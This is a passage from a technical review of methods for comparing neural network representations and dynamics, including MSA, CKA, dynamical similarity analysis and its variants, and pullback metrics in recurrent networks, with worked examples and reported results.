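- rippled: (x₁ + ε cos²(x₁/ε), x₂ + ε sin²(x₂/ε²), 0)

No point moves by more than √2 · ε, so the Procrustes distance approaches 0 as ε shrinks. But the local stretching is |1 − sin(2x₁/ε)| along the first coordinate and |1 + sin(2x₂/ε²)/ε| along the second. The first is never more than 2, while the second grows like 1/ε at almost every input. The ratio of the first to the second therefore approaches 0 almost everywhere, and the MSA distance approaches 1. With ε = 0.01, no point moves by more than 0.015, but the MSA distance is above 0.96.

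Whether such a difference matters depends on its source. A network whose responses really contain fine ripples would amplify tiny input changes, and an extrinsic measure would miss this. But a model fitted to noisy recordings could pick up similar ripples from the noise. Its metric could then be badly wrong even if its responses closely matched the true ones at every stimulus.

### CKA with a narrow kernel

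CKA also measures something close to intrinsic geometry under certain conditions. Suppose we use the RBF kernel exp(−distance²/2α²), sample the manifold densely, and make the bandwidth α very small. Only inputs that are close together then contribute. The squared distance between the responses to an input p and a neighbour p + u is approximately uᵀG(p)u, so the product of the two networks' kernel values is

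exp(−uᵀ(G + G′)u / 2α²) = exp(−uᵀḠu / α²),

where Ḡ = (G + G′)/2 is the average of the two metrics.

Adding up the contributions of all neighbours means integrating this Gaussian over u, which gives a constant times 1/√det Ḡ. The terms that come from centring the tables shrink faster than this as α goes to zero, so they drop out. CKA therefore becomes

CKA → ∫ 1/√det Ḡ dV / √(∫ 1/√det G dV · ∫ 1/√det G′ dV).

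Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino derive this limit to connect the two measures, then criticise how CKA combines the metrics. Suppose one network has the metric I everywhere, and a second doubles lengths along x₁ and halves them along x₂, so its metric is diag(4, ¼). The mean of the two metrics is Ḡ = diag(2.5, 0.625), which has determinant 1.5625, so the numerator is 1/√1.5625 = 0.8 per unit of volume. Both metrics have determinant 1, so the denominator is 1 and CKA is 0.8.

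A third network doubles all lengths, so its metric is 4I. Then Ḡ = 2.5I, and the numerator is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The third network's integral is ¼, so the denominator is √¼ = 0.5, and CKA is again 0.8. Narrow-kernel CKA therefore gives the same score to a network that distorts the input space and one that only enlarges it, whereas their MSA distances from the first network are 0.75 and 0, respectively.

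The equality relies on using the same α for both networks. If the bandwidth is instead a fraction of each network's median distance, the first and third networks have a CKA of 1. The CKA of the first and second is at most 0.8 in this limit for any two bandwidths, so CKA with separate bandwidths distinguishes the two cases. However, it still ignores only uniform scaling, whereas MSA also ignores scaling that varies from input to input.

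### What is lost with the scale

At each input, the spectral ratio is unaffected by any scale factor shared by all the eigenvalues. The MSA distance between layers with metrics G(p) and c(p)G(p) is therefore 0 for any positive function c(p) of the input p.

With one input coordinate, there is only one eigenvalue, so λmin equals λmax and the distance is always 0. MSA is therefore unsuitable for the circle network with three tanh units, because it can't distinguish the trained network from the untrained one.

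With two coordinates, MSA can detect a layer that stretches distances across a class boundary but not along it. It misses a layer that stretches distances equally in both directions near the boundary, although this also separates neighbouring inputs from different classes. The volume and Dirichlet densities would both show this stretching.

An MSA distance of 0 therefore does not guarantee that two layers have the same intrinsic geometry. Suppose one network maps a disc to itself, and another maps it onto a hemisphere by

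(x₁, x₂) → (2x₁, 2x₂, 1 − r²)/(1 + r²), where r² = x₁² + x₂².

The second network doubles lengths at the centre of the disc and leaves them unchanged at the edge, but at every point it scales all directions equally. MSA therefore gives a distance of 0, even though one surface is flat and the other is curved.

The affine-invariant distance keeps the scale. It uses the same eigenvalues but combines them as

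√(Σ (ln λᵢ)²),

so it is 0 only when every eigenvalue is 1. It is also independent of the input coordinates. Unlike MSA, it changes when we multiply one network's responses by a constant, so we have to normalise the layers first if overall size is irrelevant. A simple way is to divide each network's metrics by their average Dirichlet density.

| First metric | Second metric | MSA distance | Narrow-kernel CKA, same α | Affine-invariant distance |
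|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | diag(4, 1) | 0.5 | 0.894 | 1.39 |
| I | diag(4, ¼) | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.96 |
| I | 4I | 0 | 0.8 | 1.96 |

The affine-invariant distance also treats the last two pairs as equally different. This weakens Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's argument that CKA ties these pairs because it ignores the natural geometry of such matrices. They name the affine-invariant metric as one way to respect that geometry, yet it produces the same tie. If a measure counts both enlargement and distortion as differences, some amount of one will score the same as some amount of the other, so some pairs will tie.

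### Weakly stretched directions

The spectral ratio depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so it is sensitive to errors in directions that a layer barely stretches. Suppose a layer stretches one direction by a factor of 1 and the other by 0.1. If we overestimate the smaller factor by 0.01, the estimated metric is at a distance of 1 − 0.1/0.11 ≈ 0.09 from the true one, even though the error is only 1% of the larger factor.

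Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove a bound on the effect of such errors. It uses three quantities, measured in coordinates that give true lengths on the input manifold:

- ε, the largest amount by which the estimated Jacobian of either network can misstate the response to a step of length one;
- c, a lower limit on the strongest stretching factor in each network at almost every input;
- s and s′, the averages over the manifold of each network's strongest stretching factor divided by its weakest.

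The error in the MSA distance is then at most

(2ε/c)(s + s′).

If both layers stretch all directions by a factor of 1, an ε of 0.01 can change the distance by at most 0.04. If the weakest factor is 0.1 instead, the limit rises to 0.4, which is large for a distance between 0 and 1. This is the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. The bound applies to errors in derivatives, so predicting the responses accurately does not guarantee an accurate distance, as the rippled square shows.

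If one network collapses a direction to zero length and the other does not, the distance at that input is 1, however similar the networks are in every other direction. If both collapse it, the eigenvalue is 0/0, so the distance is undefined and the computed score would depend on rounding error. The idealised XOR networks have this problem at their folds, and any layer with fewer units than input coordinates has it everywhere.

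Adding a small multiple of G₀ to both metrics avoids this, but if the multiple is much larger than both networks' squared stretching in some direction, differences in that direction barely affect the distance. It is worth repeating the analysis with several multiples, and mapping the pointwise distances to see whether a few inputs near folds dominate the average.

Like any use of the pullback metric, MSA also requires a known input manifold and a network, or a fitted model, that we can run at any point on that manifold. Because MSA is applied to one layer in isolation, it doesn't account for whether later layers use the directions it compares.

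### Demonstrations on large models

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared the layers of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, using their manifold of images decoded from mixtures of three photographs' codes. They added noise to the mixed codes before decoding them. The geometry changed gradually from layer to layer, in line with earlier work on such networks. This shows that the method can handle a large classifier, though it was tested only on a small family of images.

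Their second demonstration used Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, under the control of a text prompt. The input manifold was the square of interpolated prompts from the previous section, with five values along each side. Since one prompt can produce many images, they replaced the pullback metric with the *Fisher information matrix*. For a probability density p(x) that depends on the coordinates π, this is

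F = E[∇ log p(x) ∇ log p(x)ᵀ],

where ∇ takes derivatives with respect to π and E averages over x. A small step has a large length under F if it makes the distribution of outputs easy to tell apart from the original.

The spectral ratio then limits how differently two models' outputs can reveal the coordinates. Suppose we estimate a smooth function of the coordinates from many samples of each model's output, then divide the variance of the best estimate from one model by that from the other. This ratio depends on the function, but its largest value is at most 1/(1 − d)² times its smallest, or 4 times when the distance d is 0.5.

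The researchers found that the information geometry changed across 20 time points of the generation process. They also varied *guidance*, a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each step, a guided model takes γ times its prediction for the prompt and adds (1 − γ) times its prediction for an empty prompt, so γ = 1 means no guidance. They tested six values of γ from 1 to 8.5. Raising γ past a certain point made the geometry more similar to the unguided model's again, especially near the end of the process. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest that the value of γ whose geometry differs most from the unguided model's might be a good choice for generating images. The comparison alone doesn't support this, because MSA doesn't measure image quality or agreement with the prompt.

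### An outside test of layer matching

MSA's developers produced these demonstrations, as well as the comparisons of training regimes and of recurrent with state-space models. An independent test by Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, was much less favourable. Like Kornblith and colleagues, they checked whether a measure could match corresponding layers across independently trained convolutional networks. With eight layers, guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

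The inputs were 1,024 images with no low-dimensional manifold connecting them, so Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani measured each layer's sensitivity along a chosen number of directions in input space, either random directions or principal components. They computed the spectral ratio at each image and averaged it across images.

| Measure | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral ratio, 16 directions | 15.3% | 39.9% |
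| Spectral ratio, 256 directions | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Affine-invariant distance at each image, 16 directions | 73.8% | 83.2% |
| Affine-invariant distance at each image, 256 directions | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| Averaged metrics (S-RAS), 768 directions | 85.1% | 93.8% |

Linear CKA, which uses the activations and no directions, matched 94.4% of the layers.

The affine-invariant distance also compares metrics image by image, yet it was far more accurate than the spectral ratio with 16 directions, so image-by-image comparison does not explain the spectral ratio's poor result. Unlike the spectral ratio, the affine-invariant distance keeps the scale and uses all the eigenvalues, and both differences probably help. With many directions, the two extreme eigenvalues can be far apart for every pair of layers, so their ratio does little to distinguish one pair from another.

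Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's own measure, S-RAS, averages each network's metrics over the images before comparing them. It adds a small multiple of the identity to each average, computes the affine-invariant distance between the two, divides it by the square root of the number of directions, and converts the result to a similarity with exp(−distance). When they removed the overall scale of each averaged metric, accuracy with 768 directions fell from 85.1% to 55.7% for random directions and from 93.8% to 78.1% for principal components, so overall sensitivity helped identify the layers.

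Averaging the metrics before comparing them can hide differences that MSA detects. Suppose one network doubles lengths along x₁ in the left half of the input square and along x₂ in the right half, and another does the reverse. Both have the average metric diag(2.5, 2.5), so S-RAS scores them as identical. MSA compares diag(4, 1) with diag(1, 4) at every input and gives a distance of 0.75.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani describe the spectral-ratio comparison as a targeted control rather than a full benchmark, because they restricted the directions to keep the computation manageable. Their result is a reason not to use MSA with dozens of input directions, but it does not test the setting Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino designed the method for, where two or three known coordinates describe the inputs.

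## Comparing how activity evolves in time

A recurrent network updates its state at every time step from its previous state and any new input. Its activation matrix has one row for each time step of each trial, so RSA, CKA and Procrustes can compare two recurrent networks just as they compare two layers. But these measures compare only the states the networks pass through, and different update rules can produce the same states.

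Suppose two networks have one unit each, both starting at 0. The first follows the rule x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), where u is the input, and receives an input of 1 at every step. The second follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) and receives 1, then 1.5, then 2. Both pass through 0, 1, 2 and 3, so their activation matrices and geometry are identical. But when the input stops, the first network's state stays the same, while the second network's state halves at each step. Small random disturbances would reveal this difference, because they persist in the first network and fade in the second.

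### Topological conjugacy

One way to define "the same dynamics" is to ask whether relabelling the states of one system gives the other. Let f and g be the rules that take each system from one state to the next. The systems are *topologically conjugate* if there is a continuous map h, with a continuous inverse, such that

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. Updating and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then updating.

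For example, f(x) = x/2 and g(y) = y/8 are conjugate on the number line, with h(x) = x³, because (x/2)³ = x³/8. Starting at 2, the first system moves to 1 and then 0.5. Starting at h(2) = 8, the second moves to 1 and then 0.125, the cubes of 1 and 0.5. The system 2x is not conjugate to either, because its trajectories move away from 0 and no continuous relabelling can make them converge. Conjugate systems have the same number of fixed points and repeating cycles, but the distances between their states can differ greatly.

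In practice h is unknown, and there are too many continuous maps to search. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, approximates each system with a linear one, so the search only has to cover matrices.

### How a matrix can describe nonlinear dynamics

Koopman theory describes how functions of the state, called *observables*, change over time, instead of the state itself. If f maps the state x to the next state, the Koopman operator turns an observable u(x) into u(f(x)). This operation is linear even if f is not, because the later value of a sum of observables is the sum of their later values. The drawback is that there are infinitely many independent observables.

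Sometimes a few are enough. Consider the system

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + x₁(t)².

The x₁² term makes the system nonlinear. But if we treat x₁² as a third variable, it follows a linear rule, since each step multiplies it by 0.81, and a 3 × 3 matrix describes all three variables exactly. Observables that the operator only multiplies by a number, such as x₁ and x₁² here, are its *eigenfunctions*. *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman* (2018) explains that eigenfunctions provide coordinates in which the operator becomes finite-dimensional.

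For a trained network, we don't know which observables to add, but delayed copies of the activity can take their place. Suppose we record only x₂. Two successive values reveal the hidden square, because x₁(t−1)² = x₂(t) − 0.5x₂(t−1). Substituting this into the update rule gives

x₂(t+1) = 1.31x₂(t) − 0.405x₂(t−1),

which predicts a nonlinear system exactly from two delayed copies. The eigenvalues of this rule are 0.81 and 0.5. The eigenvalue 0.9 is missing because x₂ doesn't depend on the sign of x₁. Takens' theorem states that, except in special cases like this one, enough delayed copies of a recorded signal reconstruct the full state up to a smooth change of coordinates. For most nonlinear systems no finite matrix is exact, so the linear fit is an approximation.

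### The steps of DSA

1. Record each network's activity at equally spaced moments, over many trials.
2. At each moment, stack the current state with p earlier ones: x(t), x(t−τ), …, x(t−pτ).
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the table of stacked states. Keep the r strongest directions and rescale them to equal variance.
4. Fit, by least squares, the r × r matrix A that takes these coordinates from one moment to the next.
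5. Find the orthogonal matrix C that minimises ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖. This minimum is the DSA distance.

C appears twice in the last step because it changes the coordinates before and after the update. If x = Cy and y(t+1) = A₂y(t), then x(t+1) = CA₂C⁻¹x(t). Unlike Procrustes distance, this minimum has no simple formula, so Ostrow and colleagues use gradient descent, which levelled off after about 200 steps. They also define an angular version that ranges from 0 to π. The two networks can have different numbers of units, but r must be the same for both.

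*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectral version that compares only eigenvalues. This version pairs the eigenvalues of A₁ with those of A₂ as closely as possible and takes the square root of the summed squared differences. *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* (2025) mentions related methods that use optimal transport to measure how far one set of eigenvalues would have to move to become the other.

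### Two pairs of matrices

Let R(θ) be a rotation of the plane by θ, and compare 0.9R(30°) with 0.9R(60°). Both systems spiral towards the origin and shrink by 10% per step, but the second turns twice as fast. If C is a rotation, it leaves the second matrix unchanged, because rotations of the plane commute. If C is a reflection, it reverses the direction of turning. There are therefore only two distances to compare:

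- 0.9 · ‖R(30°) − R(60°)‖ = 0.9 · 2√2 · sin 15° = 0.66
- 0.9 · ‖R(30°) − R(−60°)‖ = 0.9 · 2√2 · sin 45° = 1.80

The DSA distance is the smaller one, 0.66, and the spectral version gives the same value.

The two versions disagree about the matrices

D = [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] and T = [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.5]].

Both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so the spectral distance is 0. For the orthogonal version, we need the largest possible overlap between D and CTC⁻¹. Because D is symmetric, only the symmetric part of T contributes, and its eigenvalues are 1.239 and 0.161. The best C pairs the larger eigenvalues with each other, for an overlap of 0.9 · 1.239 + 0.5 · 0.161 = 1.195. The squared sizes of D and T are 1.06 and 2.06, so

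distance² = 1.06 + 2.06 − 2 · 1.195 = 0.73,

and the distance is 0.85.

The matrices differ in their eigenvectors, which are perpendicular for D but only 22 degrees apart for T. From the state (0, 1), D shrinks the activity at every step, while T stretches it to a length of about 1.5 before it decays. An invertible matrix that isn't orthogonal turns T into D, so the systems are conjugate, and 0 is the right answer if conjugacy is all that matters. Ostrow and colleagues note that C can be any invertible matrix for that purpose. The orthogonal version is more useful if temporary amplification is part of what the network does.

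### The original tests

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on systems whose dynamics they knew or controlled.

| Test | Delays | Rank r | Result with DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 networks trained on a memory task | 75 | 100 | Distances close to 0; architecture predictable only near chance |
| Three kinds of decision network | 100 | 50 | Kind predictable almost perfectly |
| Ring of states, progressively deformed | 10 | 1,000 | Angular distance between 0.05 and 0.12 |
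| Line of states, closed into a ring | 10 | 100 | Close to 0, then almost π/2 as the ring closes |
| Learning rules in convolutional networks | 4 | 45 | Rule predicted with 88.5% accuracy |
| Learning rules in three-layer linear networks | 100 | 500 | Rule predicted with 89% accuracy |

In the memory task, a network receives occasional pulses of 1 or −1 on three channels and must keep reporting the latest pulse on each. It needs eight stable states, one for each combination of latest pulses. The earlier *Universality and individuality* study had found the same arrangement of stable states in all 240 networks, so the distances between them should have been near 0, but Procrustes grouped the networks by architecture.

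The decision networks had either one stable state, two, or a line of them. As in the example with one unit, their inputs were chosen to make the average trajectories match. Noise in individual trials allowed DSA to distinguish the networks. The ring tests used a model of the brain's head-direction system, in which a bump of activity moves around a circle of neurons. Bending the ring changed the Procrustes distance but hardly affected DSA, while joining the ends of a line produced a large DSA distance.

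The last two tests treated training as a dynamical system, with epochs as time steps. Averaged over a wide range of DSA settings, accuracy was 81% for the convolutional networks and 80% for the linear networks. An earlier linear classifier had reached about 55% on convolutional network data from the same collection. The second test counted two closely related learning rules as one.

Ostrow and colleagues also removed parts of the method while comparing two networks that produced sine waves. Only the full procedure, with both delays and a linear fit, gave a low distance.

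### Does a small distance mean conjugate dynamics?

Ostrow and colleagues describe DSA as measuring how far two systems are from being conjugate. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that an orthogonal C is the wrong kind of alignment for this purpose. Conjugacy requires an alignment that comes from relabelling states. Such an alignment need not be orthogonal, and an orthogonal alignment need not come from any relabelling.

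The conjugate systems x/2 and y/8 illustrate the first problem. Fitted without delays, their matrices are the single numbers 0.5 and 0.125, so the DSA distance is 0.375. These matrices differ because the fit keeps only one observable for each system. The full Koopman operators agree, since x and x³ shrink by factors of 2 and 8 under x/2, as do the cube root of y and y under y/8. The two damped rotations are also topologically conjugate, by a map that turns each point at distance r from the origin by 30° · ln r / ln 0.9. If a relabelling and its inverse are both smooth, the eigenvalues at a fixed point must match, so the equivalence that DSA approximates is usually closer to this stricter, smooth conjugacy than to topological conjugacy.

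For the second problem, Godara and colleagues use systems that shift infinite sequences of symbols by one place. The Koopman operators of the two-symbol and three-symbol systems are orthogonally equivalent (strictly, unitarily equivalent). But the systems can't be conjugate, because the two-symbol system has 2ⁿ sequences that repeat every n places and the three-symbol system has 3ⁿ.

Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), starts with a family of candidate relabellings. For each candidate h, it fits the matrix P that predicts the second system's observables at h(x) from the first system's observables at x. The distance is the smallest value of ‖PA₁ − A₂P‖/‖P‖ over the family. In one test, which used two different sets of observables to describe the same ten systems, CSA distances had a correlation of 0.977 with the reference distances, compared with 0.671 for DSA distances.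 In another test, with delayed copies, relabelling a system that decays to a fixed point raised the DSA distance, divided by √r, from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8, while the CSA distance stayed below about 0.08.

This seems to conflict with DSA's stability on the deformed ring. Godara and colleagues show that the correct alignment is orthogonal if the relabelling preserves the weight given to each region of states. Activity that circles a ring at a steady speed may come closer to this condition than activity that decays to a point. CSA also had an advantage in these tests, because the family of relabellings it searched always contained the true one. For two trained networks we would have to guess the family, and a poor guess could make conjugate systems look different.

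### Delays, rank and noise

With too few delays, the stacked states can't reconstruct the dynamics, but more delays make the table larger and the model harder to fit. A low rank discards part of the dynamics, and a high rank adds directions that contain mostly noise. Ostrow and colleagues suggest choosing the number of delays and the rank by how well the fitted model predicts activity, but their own settings ranged from 4 to 100 delays and from rank 45 to 1,000.

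*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduces fastDSA, which chooses the rank automatically. It keeps the singular values above a threshold, set using random matrix theory as a multiple of the median singular value. When the chaotic Lorenz system, which has three variables, was projected into 128 dimensions, this threshold gave the correct rank of 3 under moderate noise. If the two systems being compared have different estimated ranks, fastDSA uses the larger one.

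The method also speeds up the search for C by letting C deviate slightly from orthogonality during optimisation. In the ring tests, fastDSA gave results similar to DSA's and was about 15 times faster, although the paper's discussion gives a 150-fold speed-up for the deformed ring. FastDSA detected the change from a line to a ring at signal-to-noise ratios from 855 down to 0.6. A faster method that compares only eigenvalues was less sensitive to the change and got worse as noise increased. It was also poor at separating two nonlinear systems with equal eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, which fastDSA separated.

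Choosing the number of delays remains a problem. Behrad and colleagues used a statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity, but found this slow. Their threshold can also overestimate the rank when there is very little noise, because the median singular value then reflects signal.

Choosing the rank separately for each pair could also make DSA violate the triangle inequality, a failure that *Koopman Operator Based Dynamical Similarity Analysis* lists among DSA's problems. The inequality holds if every system has the same rank and the minimisation is exact, by the argument given earlier for Procrustes distance. Even with the same rank, it can fail if gradient descent stops before reaching the minimum.

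Another approach to noise is to compare whole distributions of trajectories. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) does this with a form of optimal transport that accounts for temporal order. The method distinguishes systems that have the same average trajectories and the same noise correlations at each moment.

### Fast and slow processes

A matrix that describes a single time step can hide large differences between slow processes. Suppose one system's activity decays by a factor of 0.999 per step and another's by 0.998. The DSA distance is only 0.001, but after 1,000 steps the first system retains 37% of its activity and the second 14%. If the networks also contain fast oscillations, small differences between those oscillations can easily affect the distance more than the difference in slow decay does.

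*KoopSTD* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses systems that are active on several timescales at once. The method separates the timescales before estimating the Koopman eigenvalues and uses residuals to control the quality of the estimates. The residual of an eigenvalue measures how far its observable is from being multiplied by the eigenvalue at each step, so a large residual suggests that the eigenvalue is an artefact of the finite fit. Zhang and colleagues also use the method to study brains and large language models.

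### When input looks like internal dynamics

DSA fits a rule in which each state depends only on earlier states, but most recurrent networks also receive input. Suppose a unit follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), and the input shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step. With two delayed copies, the best linear rule is

x(t+1) = 1.4x(t) − 0.45x(t−1),

with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.9. The 0.9 belongs to the input, but DSA attributes it to the unit. If we drive the same unit with an input that shrinks by a factor of 0.2, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.2. The closest pairing matches 0.9 with 0.5 and 0.5 with 0.2, so the spectral distance between the unit and itself is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5.

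Huang and colleagues' InputDSA fits the input explicitly, as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). It then compares the *controllability matrices*

K = (B, AB, A²B, …),

whose blocks describe the effect of an input immediately, one step later, two steps later and so on. The distance is the smallest ‖CK₁ − K₂‖ over orthogonal C, an ordinary Procrustes problem with an exact solution. Separate scores compare the internal dynamics A and the input effects B.

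Estimating B is difficult when we record only some of the units, because input can reach them later through unrecorded ones. InputDSA therefore uses *subspace identification*, which infers a hidden state from past activity and inputs before fitting A and B. Huang and colleagues tested this on simulated networks with 20 units, of which they recorded two. They combined two choices of A with two of B and ran each combination with four different inputs. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups, shows how well the distances recovered the true groups in one example:

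| Method | Groups with the same A | Groups with the same B |
|---|---|---|
| DSA without inputs | 0.60 | – |
| Inputs added, ordinary regression | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Inputs added, subspace identification | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The true input is often unknown in brain recordings. When Huang and colleagues distorted the inputs in the simulation, the distances generally stayed correlated with the original distances at above 0.75 until the distortion was about as large as the signal. In networks trained on a reaching task, the internal distances correlated strongly with the reference even when random numbers replaced the input. Modelling the input therefore probably made little difference to the internal distances on this task.

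Of 15 agents trained to find the source of a simulated odour plume, the five most successful responded to input more similarly to one another than to the five that always failed. The two groups' internal dynamics did not differ significantly. In recordings from rats judging which side more sounds came from, a measure of how strongly input can steer the activity fell by a median of 48% after the rats committed to a choice.

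InputDSA assumes that input adds to the state, so it may miss input that changes how units interact. It also can't easily separate input from internal dynamics when the two are synchronised. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies the method to networks with fixed recurrent weights in three reinforcement-learning environments, to relate differences in wiring to differences in dynamics. It uses the simpler regression, which is less of a problem here because the networks' states are available.

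### Aligning the flow directly

If we have the equations of both networks, we can look for a nonlinear relabelling without first fitting a matrix. *DFORM* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2024) trains a smooth, approximately invertible map h from the first network's states to the second's. In continuous time, a network's equations assign a velocity to every state, forming a *vector field*. The Jacobian of h converts the first network's velocities into the second network's coordinates, and the mismatch remaining after training measures how different the two fields are.

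DFORM is based on *orbital equivalence*, which requires trajectories to follow corresponding paths in the same direction but allows their speeds to differ. Two ring networks whose activity circles at different constant speeds are orbitally equivalent but not conjugate, because conjugate systems complete a cycle in the same time. Chen and colleagues found that networks performing a standard neuroscience task could be functionally similar despite obvious differences in their stable states. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) extends the method and uses it to identify repeating cycles in models fitted to brain data. DFORM suits such fitted models better than raw recordings, which provide velocities only along the observed trajectories.

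### Dynamics that develop during training

*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether DSA could follow recurrent networks as they learned. Earlier work had shown that a network trained on a compound task combines the dynamics it would use for the parts. For example, one part may be to remember a choice during a delay, and another to choose the weaker of two stimuli.

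Guilhot and colleagues trained reference networks directly on a compound task with three parts. They trained other networks on some or all of the parts first, then trained only their input weights on the compound task. Networks trained on more of the parts first should be closer to the reference networks, and untrained networks should be furthest away. Across 72 network configurations per condition, DSA distances followed this order, while CKA and Procrustes did not.

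Over 3,456 comparisons at different stages of training, pairs of networks with a larger DSA distance also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relation was weak (R² = 0.12). DSA distinguished full, partial and no overlap between the tasks two networks had practised, but the distance did not decrease gradually as partial overlap increased. Guilhot and colleagues don't know whether this is a property of the networks or of the measure.

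Guilhot and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a state forward in time. Most trained Mamba networks had dynamics similar to those of untrained ones. The exception was the group that learned the compound task through its input weights alone. They suggest that Mamba's initial dynamics are already rich enough for these simple tasks, so training mainly changes how later layers read the state. Another possible explanation is that the networks received the same inputs, which can make their internal dynamics appear more similar under DSA than they are. InputDSA could test this explanation.

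### Different solutions to modular arithmetic

The memory-task networks all reached essentially the same solution, but networks trained on the same task don't always do so. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) trained recurrent networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. The paper computed DSA distances between all pairs of trained networks and displayed them on a two-dimensional map.

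The training runs produced a range of solutions. Some networks developed a *phase code*, which represents a number as a position in the cycle of an oscillation. This code suits the task because the network can add a number by shifting the phase, which wraps around by itself. Nothing in the architecture or the training objective explicitly encouraged oscillations. Other networks learned the task without a phase code.

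## Combining geometry and dynamics in recurrent networks

A recurrent network maps its inputs to points in state space, and these points move over time. The pullback metric describes how the points are arranged at one moment, and DSA describes how they move. Pellegrino and Chadwick combine the two by treating time as one more coordinate.

### Time as an extra coordinate

The network's state x changes according to dx/dt = f(x, u(t)), where u(t) is the input. If every trial starts from the same state and m coordinates p₁, …, pₘ specify the whole course of the input, then the state depends only on those m coordinates and the time. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that the states therefore lie on a surface of at most m + 1 dimensions. Their proof appends the coordinates and the time to the state, which gives a larger system with a unique smooth solution. Dropping the appended numbers recovers x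 but can flatten the surface or make it cross itself, so m + 1 is only an upper limit.

The number of input channels doesn't determine how many coordinates are needed to describe the inputs. Morse code, for example, uses one channel but needs infinitely many coordinates to cover all possible messages. Noise also needs infinitely many, so Pellegrino and Chadwick hold the noise fixed when they compute the surface.

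To obtain the metric, we need to know how the state depends on each input coordinate. Let aᵢ = ∂x/∂pᵢ. It starts at zero, because the input has not yet had any effect. Differentiating the network's equation with respect to pᵢ gives an auxiliary equation:

daᵢ/dt = F aᵢ + (∂f/∂u)(∂u/∂pᵢ),

where F is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier changes in the input, and the second adds the effect of the current change. For the common network dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu, this becomes

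daᵢ/dt = (WS − I)aᵢ + B ∂u/∂pᵢ,

where S is a diagonal matrix of the slopes 1 − tanh²(xⱼ). We solve this equation alongside the network's own, then place f and the aᵢ side by side as the columns of J. As before, G = JᵀJ. With a single input coordinate p, the metric is

G = [[f·f, f·a], [a·f, a·a]].

The first diagonal entry is the squared speed of the state, and the second is the state's squared sensitivity to the input. The off-diagonal entry shows whether changing the input moves the state in the same direction as the passage of time does.

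A single unit with input p and dynamics dx/dt = −x + p, starting at 0, has the solution x = p(1 − e⁻ᵗ). Its speed is f = pe⁻ᵗ, and its sensitivity to p is a = 1 − e⁻ᵗ. At the start, G is diag(p², 0) because the state is moving but does not yet depend on p. G approaches diag(0, 1) as the unit comes to rest at x = p. Pellegrino and Chadwick describe the same change in a three-unit decision model whose trajectories leave a common starting point and settle on a line of fixed points.

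They also trained a linear model to predict cursor positions from brain recordings of a person instructed to draw lines. At the start of a movement, time and line length changed the model's state in perpendicular directions. During the movement, the two directions became strongly aligned, which suggests activity travels faster for longer lines.

### Discarding an irrelevant input

In the contextual decision task, a network of 100 units receives two noisy inputs and a cue indicating which one matters. Each input's average is between −0.2 and 0.2. After 10 units of time, the network must output the sign of the relevant input. The two input coordinates and time give a three-dimensional surface for each context.

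Early in the trial, at time 0.2, the three diagonal entries of the metric were about equal. By time 10, the time entry was near zero because the network had almost stopped moving, and the entry for the irrelevant input had also shrunk a lot. Along the relevant input, the network stretched the region around zero, where the correct answer changes sign. Near that boundary only one eigenvalue of the metric remained large, so the surface had become almost a line. The effect was weaker for inputs far from the boundary.

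The directions changed as well as the lengths. At first, both inputs moved the state partly along the dominant direction of the recurrent weights. Over the trial, this alignment grew for the relevant input and fell for the irrelevant one.

To test whether the compression matters for the task, Pellegrino and Chadwick penalized deviations from a target ratio between the metric's entries for the relevant and irrelevant inputs. A target of 1 prevents the network from compressing either input relative to the other. A target of 50 makes it stretch the relevant input about seven times as much as the irrelevant one, because the entries are squared lengths.

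| Training | Mean squared error (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.968 ± 0.708 |
| Ordinary training on the task | 0.001 ± 0.002 |
| On the task, with a target ratio of 1 | 0.239 ± 0.257 |
| Recurrent weights left untrained | 0.234 ± 0.259 |
| Recurrent weights trained only for a ratio of 50, then the other weights on the task | 0.001 ± 0.001 |

Pellegrino and Chadwick conclude that this warping is necessary and sufficient for the task. The evidence for sufficiency is strong, but they overstate it when they say the recurrent weights were learned without any task information. The penalty specifies which input is relevant in each context, which is much of what the network has to learn.

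The evidence for necessity is weaker. Training the recurrent weights under the penalty brought no benefit, but this does not prove that no solution exists. A network could in principle keep both inputs at equal strength and rotate the relevant one into the direction the readout uses.

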